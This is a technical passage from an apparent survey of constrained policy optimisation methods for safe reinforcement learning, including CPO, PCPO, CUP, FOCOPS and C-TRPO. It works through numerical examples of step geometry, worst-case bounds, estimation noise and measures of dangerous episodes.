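The CPO step and the KL-projected step both end on the boundary of the linearised limit, and differ only in how far along it they end. The boundary point nearest to the current policy, with distance measured using $H$, is $(0.025, 0.05)$. Moving from there in the direction $(0.25, -0.5)$ raises reward without changing the cost. The KL-projected step ends 0.1 times this vector from that point, and the CPO step ends 0.3 times this vector from it.

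The 0.1 is $\eta$, the scale of PCPO's reward step, which is set without considering the cost. Most of that step points towards higher cost. The projection cancels that part of the movement but doesn't lengthen the rest to compensate, so the KL-projected update has a divergence of 0.005, a fifth of the 0.025 that the trust region allows. CPO uses the remaining divergence to move further along the boundary.

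The loss is largest when reward and cost rise in nearly the same direction, as they might for a robot that earns the most reward by running where it isn't allowed. For a policy exactly on its limit, the two updates have the same direction, but the KL-projected one is $\sqrt{1 - r^2/(qs)}$ times as long. This factor is about 0.32 with the example's gradients, so PCPO would need a trust region ten times larger to match CPO's step. The larger trust region would also lengthen every reward step that needs no projection.

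A longer step is also risky because the surrogates become less accurate further from the current policy. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) observe that CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantage and to the constraint having no effect on the update until the policy is close to the limit. They describe PCPO as more stable but worse at maximising reward, which is consistent with the geometry.

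### Testing the step before taking it

CPO computes its proposed step using a linearised cost, a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence and truncated conjugate-gradient solutions, so it checks the step with a backtracking line search. It computes the full surrogate cost and the average KL divergence of the proposed policy on the recorded data. If either is too high, it multiplies the step by a fixed factor below 1 and tests again, up to a set number of times. The search requires a few more passes through the network but no new experience.

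Suppose the surrogate cost in the example curves upwards, so that a step $x$ changes it by $a^T x + 2x^T x$. The CPO step then raises the cost by 0.14, more than the slack of 0.1. Multiplying the step by 0.8 reduces the increase to 0.106, which is still too much, and doing so again reduces it to 0.080, which is within the slack. The gain in surrogate reward falls from 0.30 to 0.19. With the same curvature, the KL-projected step would raise the cost by 0.105, also more than the slack, and PCPO in its published form has no search to shorten the step.

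The line search tests every candidate on states the current policy visited, so it can't detect errors that arise because the new policy visits different ones. It also helps little when the current policy is already over the limit, because shortening the step moves the candidate back towards that policy.

CPO takes about as much computation as PCPO with the KL projection. Both compute $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}a$, and CPO adds a few dot products and the line search. Each additional cost limit requires another conjugate-gradient solve. The main settings are the trust-region size, the number of conjugate-gradient iterations, and the line search's backtracking factor and maximum number of steps. CPO computes the multiplier $\lambda$ from scratch at every update, so it has no learning rate for it.

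The estimates of the cost advantage also need tuning. Achiam and colleagues used the generalized advantage estimator (GAE), which for the cost is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\kappa)^l e_{t+l}, \qquad e_t = C_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $V$ is a network's prediction of future cost, and $e_t$ is the amount by which the cost of one step exceeded the prediction. The setting $\kappa$, which most papers call $\lambda$, is between 0 and 1 and determines the weight given to later errors. For the ant and the humanoid, a $\kappa$ of 1 made the estimated cost gradient much too large and led to unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues chose 0.5, although 0.92 worked nearly as well.

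They also added a safety margin to the cost. In most tasks, this was an extra term based on a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, within 20 steps for the ant. The extra term lets the algorithm respond before the real cost occurs, but it requires training another network and choosing a time horizon and weight.

### A projection that carries its own multiplier

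Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind PCPO, introduce CUP in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*. CUP keeps the two-step structure but replaces the Fisher matrix with ordinary gradient steps. They object that CPO and PCPO approximate a non-convex problem with a convex one and offer no theory of the resulting error. CUP instead works directly on the surrogates.

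CUP has no fixed trust region. Its reward step maximises the surrogate reward minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where the divergence is between the current policy and the new one. Among the policies whose surrogate cost plus a similar penalty is within the limit, its projection step then looks for the one closest to the result of the reward step. This second penalty is a safety margin that widens as the new policy moves further from the policy that collected the data. Achiam and colleagues had derived an update with penalties of this kind that was guaranteed to respect the limit if the penalty weights were large enough. But those weights made the steps very small when $\gamma$ was close to 1, which is why CPO uses a trust region. In CUP, the user chooses the weights.

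To carry out the projection, CUP attaches a multiplier to the limit and takes gradient steps on

$$\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k+1/2}, \pi_\theta) + \lambda\big(\hat C(\pi_\theta) - h\big),$$

where $\pi_{k+1/2}$ is the policy after the reward step and $\hat C$ is the surrogate cost with its margin. This $\lambda$ weighs cost against distance from $\pi_{k+1/2}$, whereas in a Lagrangian method it weighs cost against reward. CUP carries it over from one update to the next according to

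$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda b),$$

with a learning rate $\eta_\lambda$. This has the same form as dual ascent, the rule that a Lagrangian method uses.

The accuracy of CUP's projection therefore depends on its current multiplier. In the two-parameter example, without the margin, minimising the expression above gives $x_r - \lambda H^{-1}a$. The exact KL projection has $\lambda = 0.1$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the update removes only half of the predicted excess and ends 0.1 over the limit. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it ends 0.2 below the limit, and the surrogate reward falls by 0.1.

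The rule for $\lambda$ also uses the excess cost of the current policy, which is $-0.1$ in the example, so it lowers the multiplier just as the reward step is about to break the limit. PCPO's formula uses the excess cost that the surrogate predicts after the reward step, so it turns the projection on in time. Milosevic and colleagues accordingly count CUP among the methods that rely in practice on Lagrangian-style optimisation, despite the word "projection" in its name.

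CUP's theory of the surrogates is also new. Earlier algorithms estimated advantages with GAE, but their error bounds applied to exact advantages. Yang and colleagues derive bounds for surrogates built from GAE, and recover the bound behind CPO when $\kappa$ is 0. However, when $\kappa$ is strictly between 0 and 1, the error term grows in proportion to the number of states. A robot with continuous joint angles has infinitely many states, so the bound is uninformative in that case.

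CUP's updates take little computation because a standard optimiser can perform them without conjugate gradients, which matters for large networks. But the practitioner has to choose the two penalty weights, $\kappa$, and learning rates for the parameters and the multiplier. Yang and colleagues varied one step-size setting and found that performance stayed stable, with the cost fluctuating around its limit.

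### Projecting an ideal policy onto the network

Zhang, Vuong and Ross also avoid the Fisher matrix in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), but what they project is something else. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, starts from CPO's problem before linearisation: maximise the surrogate reward, keep the surrogate cost within the limit and stay inside the trust region. It then drops the requirement that a neural network must represent the solution. If any assignment of probabilities to actions is allowed, the best policy has a simple form, which *CSPO* writes out for the case where the current policy is feasible:

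$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)} \exp\!\left(\frac{A_R(s,a) - \lambda A_C(s,a)}{\mu}\right).$$

In this formula, $a$ is an action, $A_R$ and $A_C$ are the advantages under the current policy, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities in each state sum to 1. As in CPO, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are the multipliers for the cost limit and the trust region. The ideal policy raises the probability of an action whose reward advantage outweighs its weighted cost advantage, and $\mu$ determines how sharply the probability changes.

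Suppose a robot in some state is equally likely to walk or run. Running has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, while walking has $-1$ and $-2$. With $\mu = 2$ and no weight on cost ($\lambda = 0$), the ideal probability of running is 0.73. With $\lambda = 0.4$, it is 0.55. Above $\lambda = 0.5$, it falls below the current probability of 0.5.

The network may be unable to produce these probabilities in every state at once. FOCOPS therefore adjusts the parameters by gradient steps to bring the network's policy close to the ideal one on sampled states. Zhang, Vuong and Ross call this a projection, which is correct in the geometric sense. But FOCOPS projects a policy that respects the surrogate limit onto the policies that the network can represent, whereas PCPO projects a network's policy onto the policies that respect the limit. Because the FOCOPS projection minimises only distance,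 the nearest representable policy can exceed the limit.

The formula also needs values for $\lambda$ and $\mu$. The best values depend on $Z(s)$ in every state, so they have no closed form like CPO's. *CSPO* classifies FOCOPS as a first-order primal-dual method, one that adjusts the policy and the multipliers together, and Milosevic and colleagues group it with CUP. FOCOPS is simple to implement and needs only first derivatives, but the practitioner has to manage multipliers again, and even the ideal policy breaks the limit if $\lambda$ is too low.

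### Building the limit into the trust region

Milosevic and colleagues instead keep the Fisher matrix and remove the separate cost constraint. Their algorithm, Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), changes the measure of distance between policies so that a policy over the limit is infinitely far from a feasible one. Any trust region of finite size then contains only feasible policies, so an ordinary trust-region step stays within the limit.

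The new distance adds a barrier term to the KL divergence:

$$\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_k) + \beta\left[c - (m - c)\log\frac{m}{m - c}\right].$$

Here $m = -b$ is the slack of the current policy, and $c$ is the change in cost that the surrogate predicts for $\pi$. If $c$ is at least $m$, the distance is infinite. $\beta$ determines how strongly the barrier acts on smaller changes. With a slack of 0.1, a predicted increase of 0.05 adds $0.015\beta$ to the distance.

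In practice C-TRPO replaces this distance with a quadratic approximation, as TRPO does. The barrier then amounts to one extra term in the Fisher matrix:

$$H_C = H + \frac{\beta}{m}\, a a^T.$$

The extra term makes movement along the cost gradient count as a longer step, and more so as the slack shrinks. Updates therefore turn parallel to the limit before the policy reaches it. In the two-parameter example with $\beta = 1$, the step before the line search is about $(0.076, -0.113)$. This step gains nearly as much reward as the KL projection but keeps most of the slack.

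| | Step | Gain in surrogate reward | Slack left | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO, KL projection | (0.05, 0) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.005 |
| CPO | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.025 |
| C-TRPO, $\beta = 1$ | (0.076, −0.113) | 0.19 | 0.062 | 0.018 |

C-TRPO gives up reward within this update because it counts the rise in cost as part of the distance, whereas PCPO does so because it leaves most of its trust region unused. C-TRPO's barrier is in the distance and not in the objective, so it doesn't change which policy is best. A barrier subtracted from the reward would keep the final policy some way inside the limit. Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version of C-TRPO with infinitely small steps converges to the optimal feasible policy, provided that there are finitely many states and actions and the parametrisation can represent every policy.

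The guarantee of zero violations also holds only for an idealised version that starts from a safe policy and uses the true cost of each candidate. The implemented algorithm uses the surrogate cost instead. Its quadratic approximation of the distance doesn't become infinite at the cost limit, so a line search has to check that the step stays within the full distance. Milosevic and colleagues show that C-TRPO approaches CPO as $\beta$ goes to zero, but this holds only for the full distance. In the quadratic version, $H_C$ approaches $H$, so the proposed step approaches the plain reward step, which the line search can only shorten. In the example, this would limit the gain to 0.17, compared with 0.30 for CPO.

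C-TRPO takes no more computation than CPO. It needs only one conjugate-gradient solution, because multiplying a vector by $a a^T$ takes a single dot product. It adds two settings, $\beta$ and a rule for when training may return to maximizing reward after the policy has broken the limit. Milosevic and colleagues recommend $\beta = 1$ and found that returns start to fall above that. But they define costs with a factor of $1 - \gamma$, so the equivalent in the units used here is 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.995$.

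### Limits in order of priority

The methods so far treat all cost limits as equally important, which doesn't help when the limits conflict. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses tasks where the designer can rank the requirements. For example, a car changing lanes should avoid collisions first, stay in its lane second and regulate its speed third.

LPPG-RL computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each objective, with $g_1$ for the most important one and $g_M$ for the least. It then looks for the update direction $d$ closest to $g_M$ that doesn't make any higher objective worse, to first order:

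$$\min_d \; \|d - g_M\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^T d \ge -\epsilon_i,$$

where the tolerances $\epsilon_i$ are normally zero. This projects a gradient, and the distance is the ordinary one between parameter vectors. The direction $d = 0$ always satisfies the conditions, so the problem has a solution however badly the objectives conflict.

Qiu and colleagues compute the projection with Dykstra's algorithm, a refinement of alternating projections. It also projects onto one condition after another, but it stores the correction made for each condition and adds it back before projecting onto that condition again. This ensures that the procedure converges to the nearest point that satisfies all the conditions. In a navigation task with a map boundary, an obstacle and one goal, Dykstra's algorithm took 0.93 milliseconds per search, compared with 18.3 for the fastest of three general-purpose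 solvers. It was only slightly faster than the fastest solver with 50 goals, and slightly slower with 100.

A ranking can't express a cost limit, though. If low cost ranks above reward in the two-parameter example, the higher-ranked gradient is $-a$ and the projected direction is $(0.4, -0.8)$, which leaves the cost unchanged. A step in that direction to the edge of the trust region would gain 0.16 in surrogate reward and use none of the slack. If the policy were over its limit, the same projection would keep the cost above the limit.

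A second component, subproblem exploration, partly compensates for this. At each update, LPPG-RL draws a random number $N$ and considers only the $N$ most important objectives, so that each objective is sometimes the one to improve. If the resulting direction is zero, it drops the least important objective and tries again. With one cost and one reward, about half of the updates would reduce cost and ignore reward, even when the cost was already low enough. In the one-goal task, an agent trained without subproblem exploration ran into the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues stress that their method needs no hand-tuned thresholds or weights, but they tested it only in two-dimensional navigation. The method suits requirements that have a clear order but no natural numerical limit.

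### Correcting actions at run time

Methods for per-step limits often use a filter, which leaves the policy unchanged and replaces only its unsafe actions. Achiam and colleagues mention one such system for driving, published by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua in 2016. A network learns what the car should aim for, and a planner without learning chooses the trajectory and enforces the safety constraints.

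A filter that picks the nearest safe action also performs a projection, but onto the set of safe actions in the current state. It requires a reliable way to tell which actions are unsafe, and it guarantees nothing about the policy's parameters.

Suppose that a network chooses between a safe action with no cost and a risky one with cost 1, under a limit of 0.5. It chooses the risky action nine times out of ten, and a filter blocks it every time. The measured cost is 0, so an algorithm that computes the excess cost from these data finds a slack of 0.5 and does not project. The network is safe with the filter, but its expected cost without the filter is 0.9, so copying its parameters to a robot that lacks the filter gives that robot a policy that breaks the limit.

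## Checking whether the limit holds after an update

The theorems in the CPO and PCPO papers allow an update to break the limit. They bound the excess, but with ordinary settings that bound can be higher than the limit itself. This is weaker than what the papers claim. Achiam and colleagues presented CPO as the first policy search algorithm that works for neural networks and guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training, and Yang and colleagues write that PCPO's projection ensures constraint satisfaction throughout learning.

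### The worst case for one update

If the current policy is feasible, CPO and the KL version of PCPO have the same bound:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le h + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon_C = \max_s \Big|\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{k+1}}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

$\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses the rest. A value of 0.1 is modest when one unsafe step costs 1.

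With $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound permits an excess of 14, so under a limit of 10 the updated policy could have an expected cost of 24 without contradicting the theorem. For comparison, a policy that incurred a cost of 1 at every step would have a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

| Settings, with $\epsilon_C = 0.1$ | $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | Permitted excess | Total at a cost of 1 per step |
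|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 14 | 100 |
| PCPO, robot tasks | 0.995 | 0.0001 | 56 | 200 |
| CPO, robot tasks | 0.995 | 0.01 | 563 | 200 |
| PCPO, traffic tasks | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 1,413 | 1,000 |

In the last two rows, the permitted excess is larger than the total for a policy that is unsafe at every step, so every policy satisfies the bound.

The table holds $\epsilon_C$ fixed, but it is zero for an unchanged policy and grows with the step. Halving the step roughly halves both $\sqrt{2\delta}$ and $\epsilon_C$, which cuts the permitted excess to about a quarter. *CSPO* makes the same point about the linearised constraint, whose error shrinks with the square of the step, while the intended change in cost shrinks only in proportion to the step. Reducing the excess from 14 to 1 would therefore take steps about 3.7 times shorter, or a $\delta$ of about 0.000007.

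No program can compute $\epsilon_C$ during training, because the maximum covers every state, including those the agent has never visited. The bound is a good reason to take small steps, but it can't serve as a test of whether a particular update was safe.

### Why the bound holds

The surrogate cost is inexact because it uses the old policy's states. The error is at most $\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the total difference between the two state distributions. Achiam and colleagues bound that difference by

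$$\sum_s \big|d^{\pi'}(s) - d^{\pi_k}(s)\big| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi',\pi_k)[s]\big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because one different action can send the agent to a different state and so affect every later step. Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest distance across all states, but the average is more useful because an algorithm can estimate it from the states in its data.

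The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, to convert the trust region's limit on the KL divergence into a limit on the total variation distance. If the average KL divergence is at most $\delta$, the average total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$, and multiplying by the 2 in the previous formula gives the $\sqrt{2\delta}$ in the bound.

With $\delta = 0.0001$, the action probabilities differ by no more than 0.007 on average. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound on the difference between the state distributions is 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. In the worst case, this small change in how the robot acts could shift 70% of the probability to different states. Few tasks are that sensitive, so the actual excess over the limit is usually far smaller than the bound allows.

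The proof also needs the new policy to meet the surrogate limit and stay inside the trust region. CPO imposes both conditions directly. In PCPO, only the reward step respects the trust region, and the projection then moves the policy again. Yang and colleagues therefore have to show that the projection does not take it further from where it started. For a current policy $\pi_k$ inside a convex set, they use an inequality that resembles Pythagoras's theorem:

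$$\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k, \pi_{k+1/2}) \ge \overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k, \pi_{k+1}) + \overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{k+1}, \pi_{k+1/2}).$$

The projected policy $\pi_{k+1}$ is thus at least as close to $\pi_k$ as the reward-step policy $\pi_{k+1/2}$ was. In the two-parameter example, the reward step has a divergence of 0.025, the projected step 0.005, and the correction between them 0.010. If the current policy already exceeds the limit, it lies outside the set and the inequality fails. For that case, Yang and colleagues give a looser bound that grows with the excess.

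The argument doesn't cover the L2 projection, which can increase the divergence that the trust region limits. With $H$ and $\delta$ from the two-parameter example, but $g = (0, 1)$, $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the reward step is $(0, 0.224)$, which changes only the parameter to which the policy is less sensitive. The L2 projection moves the step to $(-0.112, 0.112)$. This is a shorter vector, but it also changes the more sensitive parameter, so the divergence rises from 0.025 to 0.031. If the policy were 100 times as sensitive to the first parameter as to the second, instead of 4 times, the projected step would have about 25 times the divergence that the trust region allows.

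### From the theorem to the code

CPO's bound holds for any class of policies if the algorithm solves the update problem exactly. PCPO's bound also requires the set of policies that meet the surrogate limit to be closed and convex. This is true if a policy can be any table of action probabilities, because the surrogate is linear in those probabilities. But a network can't represent every table. Averaging the action probabilities of two networks may give a policy that no setting of the parameters reproduces, so the set of feasible network policies is generally not convex.

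The proof for PCPO also treats the KL divergence as symmetric, because the trust region measures it in one direction and the inequality above in the other. This is nearly true for small changes but less accurate for rare actions: if an update raises an action's probability from 1% to 2%, and there is only one other action, the divergence is 0.0039 in one direction and 0.0031 in the other. Both proofs assume exact advantages and exact averages over states, and Achiam and colleagues' proof covers only finitely many states and actions. Yang and colleagues' proof includes the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ that their algorithm leaves out of the cost constraint, so the theorem doesn't cover a program that follows the algorithm as printed.

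Working code replaces each exact quantity with an approximation. It linearises the cost, estimates $b$, $g$ and $a$ from a finite batch, and solves for $H^{-1}a$ approximately. More recent guarantees depend on similar idealisations. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses projection to remove conflicts between reward and a long-horizon measure of risk, then chooses an update from the interior of the set of risk-reducing directions. The proof that each update raises reward and lowers risk requires exact gradients, a smooth objective and a sufficiently small step. Violation rates were low in the paper's four benchmarks, a more modest result than the theorem's guarantee.

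Some of the approximations seem to do little harm. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which combines a reward direction and a cost direction in each update, compares predicted changes with actual ones. The linear approximation predicted improvements in cost accurately. The quadratic approximation overestimated the KL divergence, which made the trust region stricter than necessary. These results are encouraging for other methods that use the same approximations, but they come from a different update rule. An accurate linearisation also does not correct a noisy estimate of the starting policy's cost.

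### How noise breaks the limit

Suppose the limit is 25, the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, and the algorithm runs 30 episodes before each update. The standard error of the average cost is then $20/\sqrt{30} \approx 3.7$. If a policy's expected cost is exactly at the limit, the measured average will be below 21.3 or above 28.7 in about a third of batches.

An active projection moves the policy to where the estimated cost equals the limit of 25, so the true cost is above 25 whenever the estimate is too low. If the error is symmetric, that happens about half the time, even if the rest of the calculation is exact. With a normally distributed error, those updates exceed the limit by 2.9 on average. The same error also makes a policy at its limit appear infeasible in half of all batches, so the estimate can't be used to determine whether the bound for a feasible start applies.

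The standard error falls slowly as the number of episodes grows. Yang and colleagues used batches of 200 episodes for the ant, which would reduce the standard error in this example to 1.4, but reducing it to 1 would take 400. They also tried batches 1% of the usual size, which for the point mass meant 500 time steps per update, or ten Circle episodes. Reward and cost fluctuated more, but PCPO still satisfied the constraint better than CPO.

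Noise in the cost gradient is worse than noise in the average, because its effect doesn't cancel out. The algorithm uses the same estimated gradient to choose the direction of the correction and to predict how much it will lower the cost. In the two-parameter example, the true gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the L2 projection has to remove a predicted excess of 0.2. Suppose the estimate is equally likely to be $(2.5, 0)$ or $(1.5, 2)$, so that it is right on average. The projected policy ends 0.08 over the limit with the first estimate and exactly on the limit with the second, so the average excess is 0.04 even though the error in the gradient is symmetric. This happens because any such error makes the estimated gradient longer on average, so the algorithm overestimates how much its correction will lower the cost. With thousands of parameters, many small errors can add up to a substantial increase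 in length.

Advantage estimates can also be biased in one direction. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) addresses estimates that are too low, which make an unsafe update look safe. It keeps CPO's constraint but uses a corrected cost advantage, so the update has the same form and an implementer can reuse the solver.

A simpler mistake is to compare an undiscounted total with a limit on the discounted total. Yang and colleagues define the limit for discounted cost, but their learning curves show undiscounted cost against the same limit. If an ant's costs are spread evenly over a 500-step episode and $\gamma = 0.995$, a discounted total of 10 corresponds to an undiscounted total of about 27. A policy can therefore meet the limit that the algorithm enforces but appear to be far over it on the graph.

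### Line searches, margins and smaller steps

CPO's line search rejects a step if the surrogate cost, computed without linearising, is too high. Yang and colleagues ran CPO with and without the line search, using $\delta = 0.01$. Without it, reward varied more between runs, especially in Circle with the point mass, but the policies satisfied the constraint slightly sooner. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the search matters less when $\delta$ is smaller, which would justify its absence from PCPO. The conjecture is plausible for errors from curvature, which shrink quickly as the step gets smaller.

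A line search protects much less against noise, because it tests the step on the same batch that produced it. An implementer could compute the update from half of the episodes and test it on the other half. The test would then be independent of the errors in the update, but estimates from each half would have a standard error about 1.4 times as large as those from the full batch.

The most direct remedy for noise is to aim below the limit. In the example with 30 episodes, aiming at 19 instead of 25 reduces the chance of exceeding the limit from 50% to about 5%, if the noise in the average cost is normal and is the only source of error. With 200 episodes, aiming at 22.7 has the same effect. Aiming lower sacrifices any reward the policy could have earned by using the full limit. A larger batch needs a smaller margin, so the reward it preserves partly offsets the extra sampling.

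*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the margin depend on the data by adding a quantile from the tail of the cost distribution to the predicted cost in CPO's constraint. A task with rare episodes of very high cost therefore gets a wider margin than one with steady costs.

Cost shaping is the name that Achiam and colleagues give to the safety margin they added to the cost:

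$$C^+ = C + \Delta,$$

where $\Delta \ge 0$ is the learned estimate of the risk of soon entering an unsafe state. An average $\Delta$ of 0.02 over a 500-step episode adds about 3.7 to the ant's discounted total. If the algorithm holds the shaped cost at the limit of 10, the true cost is then 6.3. Shaping also gives the algorithm a smoother signal when costs are sparse.

This margin varies with the task and with what the predictor has learned. Achiam and colleagues gave $\Delta$ a weight of 1 in the Circle tasks and 0.01 when the ant gathered apples. They didn't use shaping when the point mass gathered apples, because those episodes last only 15 steps.

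"Constrained Policy Optimization" includes an ablation that compares the true cost of CPO with and without shaping. Shaping generally improved adherence to the limit and almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. Without it, CPO was still close to satisfying the constraint. The result supports using some margin. The learning curves in the paper's main results show CPO settling almost exactly at the limit, but they plot the shaped cost in every task except the one without shaping. For the point mass in Circle, for instance, the true cost was lower than the curve. Yang and colleagues did not use the learned predictor in their experiments, so the CPO in their comparisons lacked this margin.

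When the measured cost is below the limit, smaller steps reduce the damage from a wrong estimate. Within the trust region, the surrogate cost can rise by at most $\sqrt{2\delta\, a^T H^{-1} a}$, which is 0.32 in the two-parameter example. Dividing $\delta$ by 100 reduces this to 0.032, so a policy with a slack of 0.1 can't cross the linearised limit in one update, however wrong the estimate of $b$ is. But training then needs about ten times as many updates to cover the same distance, each with a new batch of episodes. A persistent bias can still gradually move the policy over the limit.

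### Bad episodes under a good average

Because the limit applies only to an average, a policy can meet it and still have dangerous episodes. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) measured how much the cost of bad episodes exceeds the average. One of their tasks rewards an agent for approaching the centre of a circular region, but adds a cost of 1 for each step it spends inside. The second-hardest version has notches in the region's edge that can trap a learner. In that version, CPO's final policies had an average cost of 4.94, just within the limit of 5, but the worst half of their episodes averaged 6.35.

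The gap was much larger in a navigation task with a limit of 25, where CPO's average cost was 42.6 and the worst half of the episodes averaged 85.2. Since 85.2 is exactly twice 42.6, the better half must have had zero cost. The average also shows that these policies exceeded the limit, by 70%, but not that they had a mix of episodes with no cost and episodes with very high cost.

The total cost of an episode also doesn't show how the cost accumulated. Eckel and colleagues compare two paths with similar totals. One spends eight steps in a row inside the forbidden region, while the other repeatedly touches its edge but never stays for more than three steps. They argue that long violations are more harmful and that the agent learns less from them, because it learns where the boundary is by spending time near it.

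Their metric, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), is based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. To compute it:

1. For each episode, divide the length of the longest run by the length of the episode. In an episode of 50 steps, a run of eight gives 0.16 and a run of three gives 0.06.
2. Take the largest of these values in each batch of episodes.
3. Average the batch values over a third of the training run, optionally keeping only the highest 10% to concentrate on the worst behaviour.

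Separate values for each third of training prevent a safe final phase from concealing a dangerous start.

In the hardest version of the circular task, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, with 11% of training steps unsafe. WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst episodes instead of all episodes. But in the last third of training, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC 0.50. The comparison favours WCSAC, because the maximum over the ten episodes in a CPO batch tends to be higher than the value from the single episode in a WCSAC batch. Each algorithm had only three runs, but the difference is large.

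A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. In the same task, a version of TRPO with an adaptive cost multiplier had an EMCC of 0.19 in the last third. It had learned to cut straight through the forbidden region, at an average cost of 9 against a limit of 5. The path was short, so the run of unsafe steps was also short. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metric together with the expected cost.

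EMCC describes bad episodes after they have happened. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead puts a limit on their probability during training. It takes its name from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P(\text{cost} \ge m + t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}.$$

To guarantee a probability of at most 2%, the value used in the paper's experiments, $t$ has to be $7\sigma$. For a policy with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 20, this guarantees only that 98% of episodes have a cost below 165. If no more than 2% of episodes may reach 25, a policy with a mean of 4 needs a standard deviation of 3 or less. The requirement is strict because the inequality has to hold for every possible distribution. A normal distribution would need only about $2\sigma$. In the experiments, this conservatism helped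 keep the probability of violation low, with little variation late in training.

The same paper reports the percentage of its 30 training runs in which the probability of a violation, averaged over the second half of training, stayed within 2%. This percentage is more informative than a mean over runs, which can look acceptable even when a few runs are unsafe. Someone who trains one policy and deploys it needs to know how often a run succeeds.

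### Testing each policy before accepting it

The projection method of Cao and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee because it runs each new policy before accepting it. Training starts from a safe backup controller, and a neural network adds a correction to its output. The network's final layers start at zero, so the first combined policy behaves exactly like the backup controller. The method also needs a safety measurement $v(\theta)$ that is zero or negative when the policy is safe, such as the largest deviation from a path minus the permitted deviation. The algorithm must be able to evaluate $v$ for any parameters, but it doesn't need the gradient of $v$.

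Their central assumption is that $v$ is smooth near the current parameters. For any change $\Delta$ up to a certain length,

$$\big|v(\theta + \Delta) - v(\theta) - \nabla v(\theta)^T\Delta\big| \le \frac{\ell}{2}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where the constant $\ell$ limits the curvature. Suppose that the algorithm has tested one change $\Delta$ and wants to know what fraction $\xi$ of it is safe. The assumption makes the following condition sufficient:

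$$(1-\xi)\,v(\theta) + \xi\, v(\theta+\Delta) + \frac{\ell}{2}(\xi^2 + \xi)\|\Delta\|^2 \le 0.$$

The first two terms form a straight line between the two measurements, and the third is a margin for curvature. If $v$ is $-1$ at the current parameters and 1 after a change of length 1, the straight line alone would allow half of the change. With $\ell = 0.5$, the condition allows 42%. The full algorithm extends this approach to combinations of several recent changes.

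Since nobody knows $\ell$ for a neural network, the algorithm estimates it from earlier measurements. It then evaluates $v$ for the proposed policy. If the policy fails, the algorithm raises its estimate of $\ell$, computes a more cautious update and tests again. The guarantee follows by induction because the first policy is safe and each later one must pass the test before it replaces a safe policy. For control tasks, Cao and colleagues also prove stability. If every accepted policy satisfies conditions that keep the system in a certified region and bring it closer to its target at each step, the system will stay in that region and settle at the target if it starts nearby.

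This avoids the main weakness of the CPO and PCPO bounds, which depend on an unchecked prediction. But the tests cover a finite set of scenarios, and the stability proof requires its conditions to hold at every state in the region. The theory also assumes a deterministic system, in which one run of a scenario gives an exact result. With random costs, each test would give only an estimate, with the sampling error described above, and a policy could pass by luck.

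The guarantee also applies only to the policies that the algorithm accepts. The algorithm evaluates the raw gradient step before projecting it, to find out where the safe region ends, and that step may be unsafe. It may also evaluate and reject several proposals in the same update. In a simulator these tests take only computing time, but on a real robot they could cause the accidents that the constraint is meant to prevent.

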